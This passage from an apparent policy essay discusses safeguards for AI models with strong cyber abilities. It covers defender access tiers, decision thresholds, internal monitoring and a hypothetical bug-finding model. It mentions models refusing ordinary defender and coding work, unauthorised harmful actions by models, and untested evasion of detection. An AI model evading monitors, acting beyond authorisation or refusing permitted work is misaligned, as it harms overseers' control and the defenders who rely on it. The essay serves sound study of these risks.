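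Blue includes vulnerability triage, or deciding which flaws need attention first. But according to SiliconANGLE, it does not support working out whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited, and triage often depends on this. Only approved businesses can apply for Red, so a volunteer who maintains an important open-source program generally can't use it. Well-staffed maintainers such as Mozilla are less affected, because they can fix a flaw without waiting for an exploit.

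Some safeguards also block work they are supposed to allow. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added in June flags even more ordinary coding work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across leading models. OpenAI warns that even after approval, Daybreak may refuse a request that appears to be for offensive use or is too ambiguous.

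The promised access can also take a long time to arrive. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would give Blue users Astra's advanced security abilities after an initial group of testers. In November, Blue users still had only the standard version.

### Acting before there is proof

OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that finding before tightening security, staff would have kept training and using the model under weaker controls. The company had also acted early on biology in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High level.

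How sure a developer should be that a model is dangerous before imposing a safeguard depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If leaving out a needed safeguard would do 20 times as much harm as imposing an unneeded one, the developer should act once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Waiting for 95% certainty would make sense only if the unneeded safeguard did 19 times as much harm as the missing one.

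But "cannot rule out" is too loose a rule by itself, because tests can rarely rule anything out. A model that fails on 20 hardened targets in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 14%. To bring that limit below 5%, a developer would need 59 failures in a row, and a single browser took Astra 41 hours. Unless the developer also decides how much risk it will accept, it could keep every new model under restriction indefinitely.

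The evidence needed to trigger a safeguard should also depend on how much harm the safeguard itself does. Isolating test machines and encrypting weights mostly inconvenience the developer's own staff, so even a small chance of danger justifies them. Withholding a model from defenders for months leaves flaws unpatched, so it requires stronger evidence. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with Astra, tightening internal controls as soon as it suspected Critical ability and deciding the terms of public access after more testing.

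### Safeguards before release

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. For models at Astra's level, OpenAI now plans for both misuse by malicious people and harmful actions by the model that nobody authorised. The second danger begins during training, so OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards for internal use.

Customer safeguards offer little protection at that stage, because evaluators often turn them off and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's classifiers. OpenAI therefore relies internally on encryption, access controls and monitoring, and staff can stop a run. It also tests whether an Astra model stays within its limits before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent, and a poor result can block that use.

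The test environment must be secure before evaluators have a model's first results, because they can only learn whether it can break into hardened systems by letting it try. Safeguards for the test itself therefore need a different trigger, and one option is the previous model's results. GPT-5.6 Sol produced partial exploits against hardened software, which was reason enough to test its successor under controls suited to a model that could complete them.

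### A strong bug finder that rarely writes exploits

Suppose a new model finds 60 unknown flaws in widely used programs, and the best public model finds only 20 of them with the same budget. The new model exploits 8% of the flaws in ExploitGym and produces no working exploit in 20 trials on hardened targets. Nobody has tested whether it can evade detection.

If the developer requires extra safeguards only after a model has been shown to write exploits for hardened targets, it can release this model with ordinary safeguards. If the developer must instead rule out that ability, 20 failures are too few, and it must run more trials or restrict exploit requests in the meantime. The restriction would affect users little, since the model is poor at writing exploits.

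Under a discovery trigger, the 40 flaws that the public model missed would require immediate action. The developer would report all 60 flaws, give maintainers early access, and keep the public from using the model for deep searches of other people's software. It could relax that limit once maintainers had shipped fixes or other public models could find flaws as well as this one.

The model's ability to run a campaign remains unknown. Even an agent that is weak at writing exploits can cross a poorly secured network with stolen passwords. The model's ability to evade detection was not tested, but OpenAI's recent models have averaged about 50% on Irregular's evasion challenges, which is a more sensible starting guess than assuming the model would always get caught. A developer whose safeguards depend on campaign ability would have to run the model on a monitored range before deciding whether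 to apply them.

To judge the whole system, the developer would give the 60 flaws to the best exploit-writing model that attackers can obtain, much as Anthropic did in its Firefox trials. If that model could exploit a tenth of them, the two models together would produce about six zero-day exploits. Around four of these would use flaws that the public model had not found, so the new model would add that risk even though it wrote none of the exploits.

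The developer has enough evidence to give maintainers a head start and to block exploit requests from the public. It can also let everyone use the model to review and repair their own code. It should test how well the model avoids detection on a monitored network before letting unvetted users run the model unattended for days.
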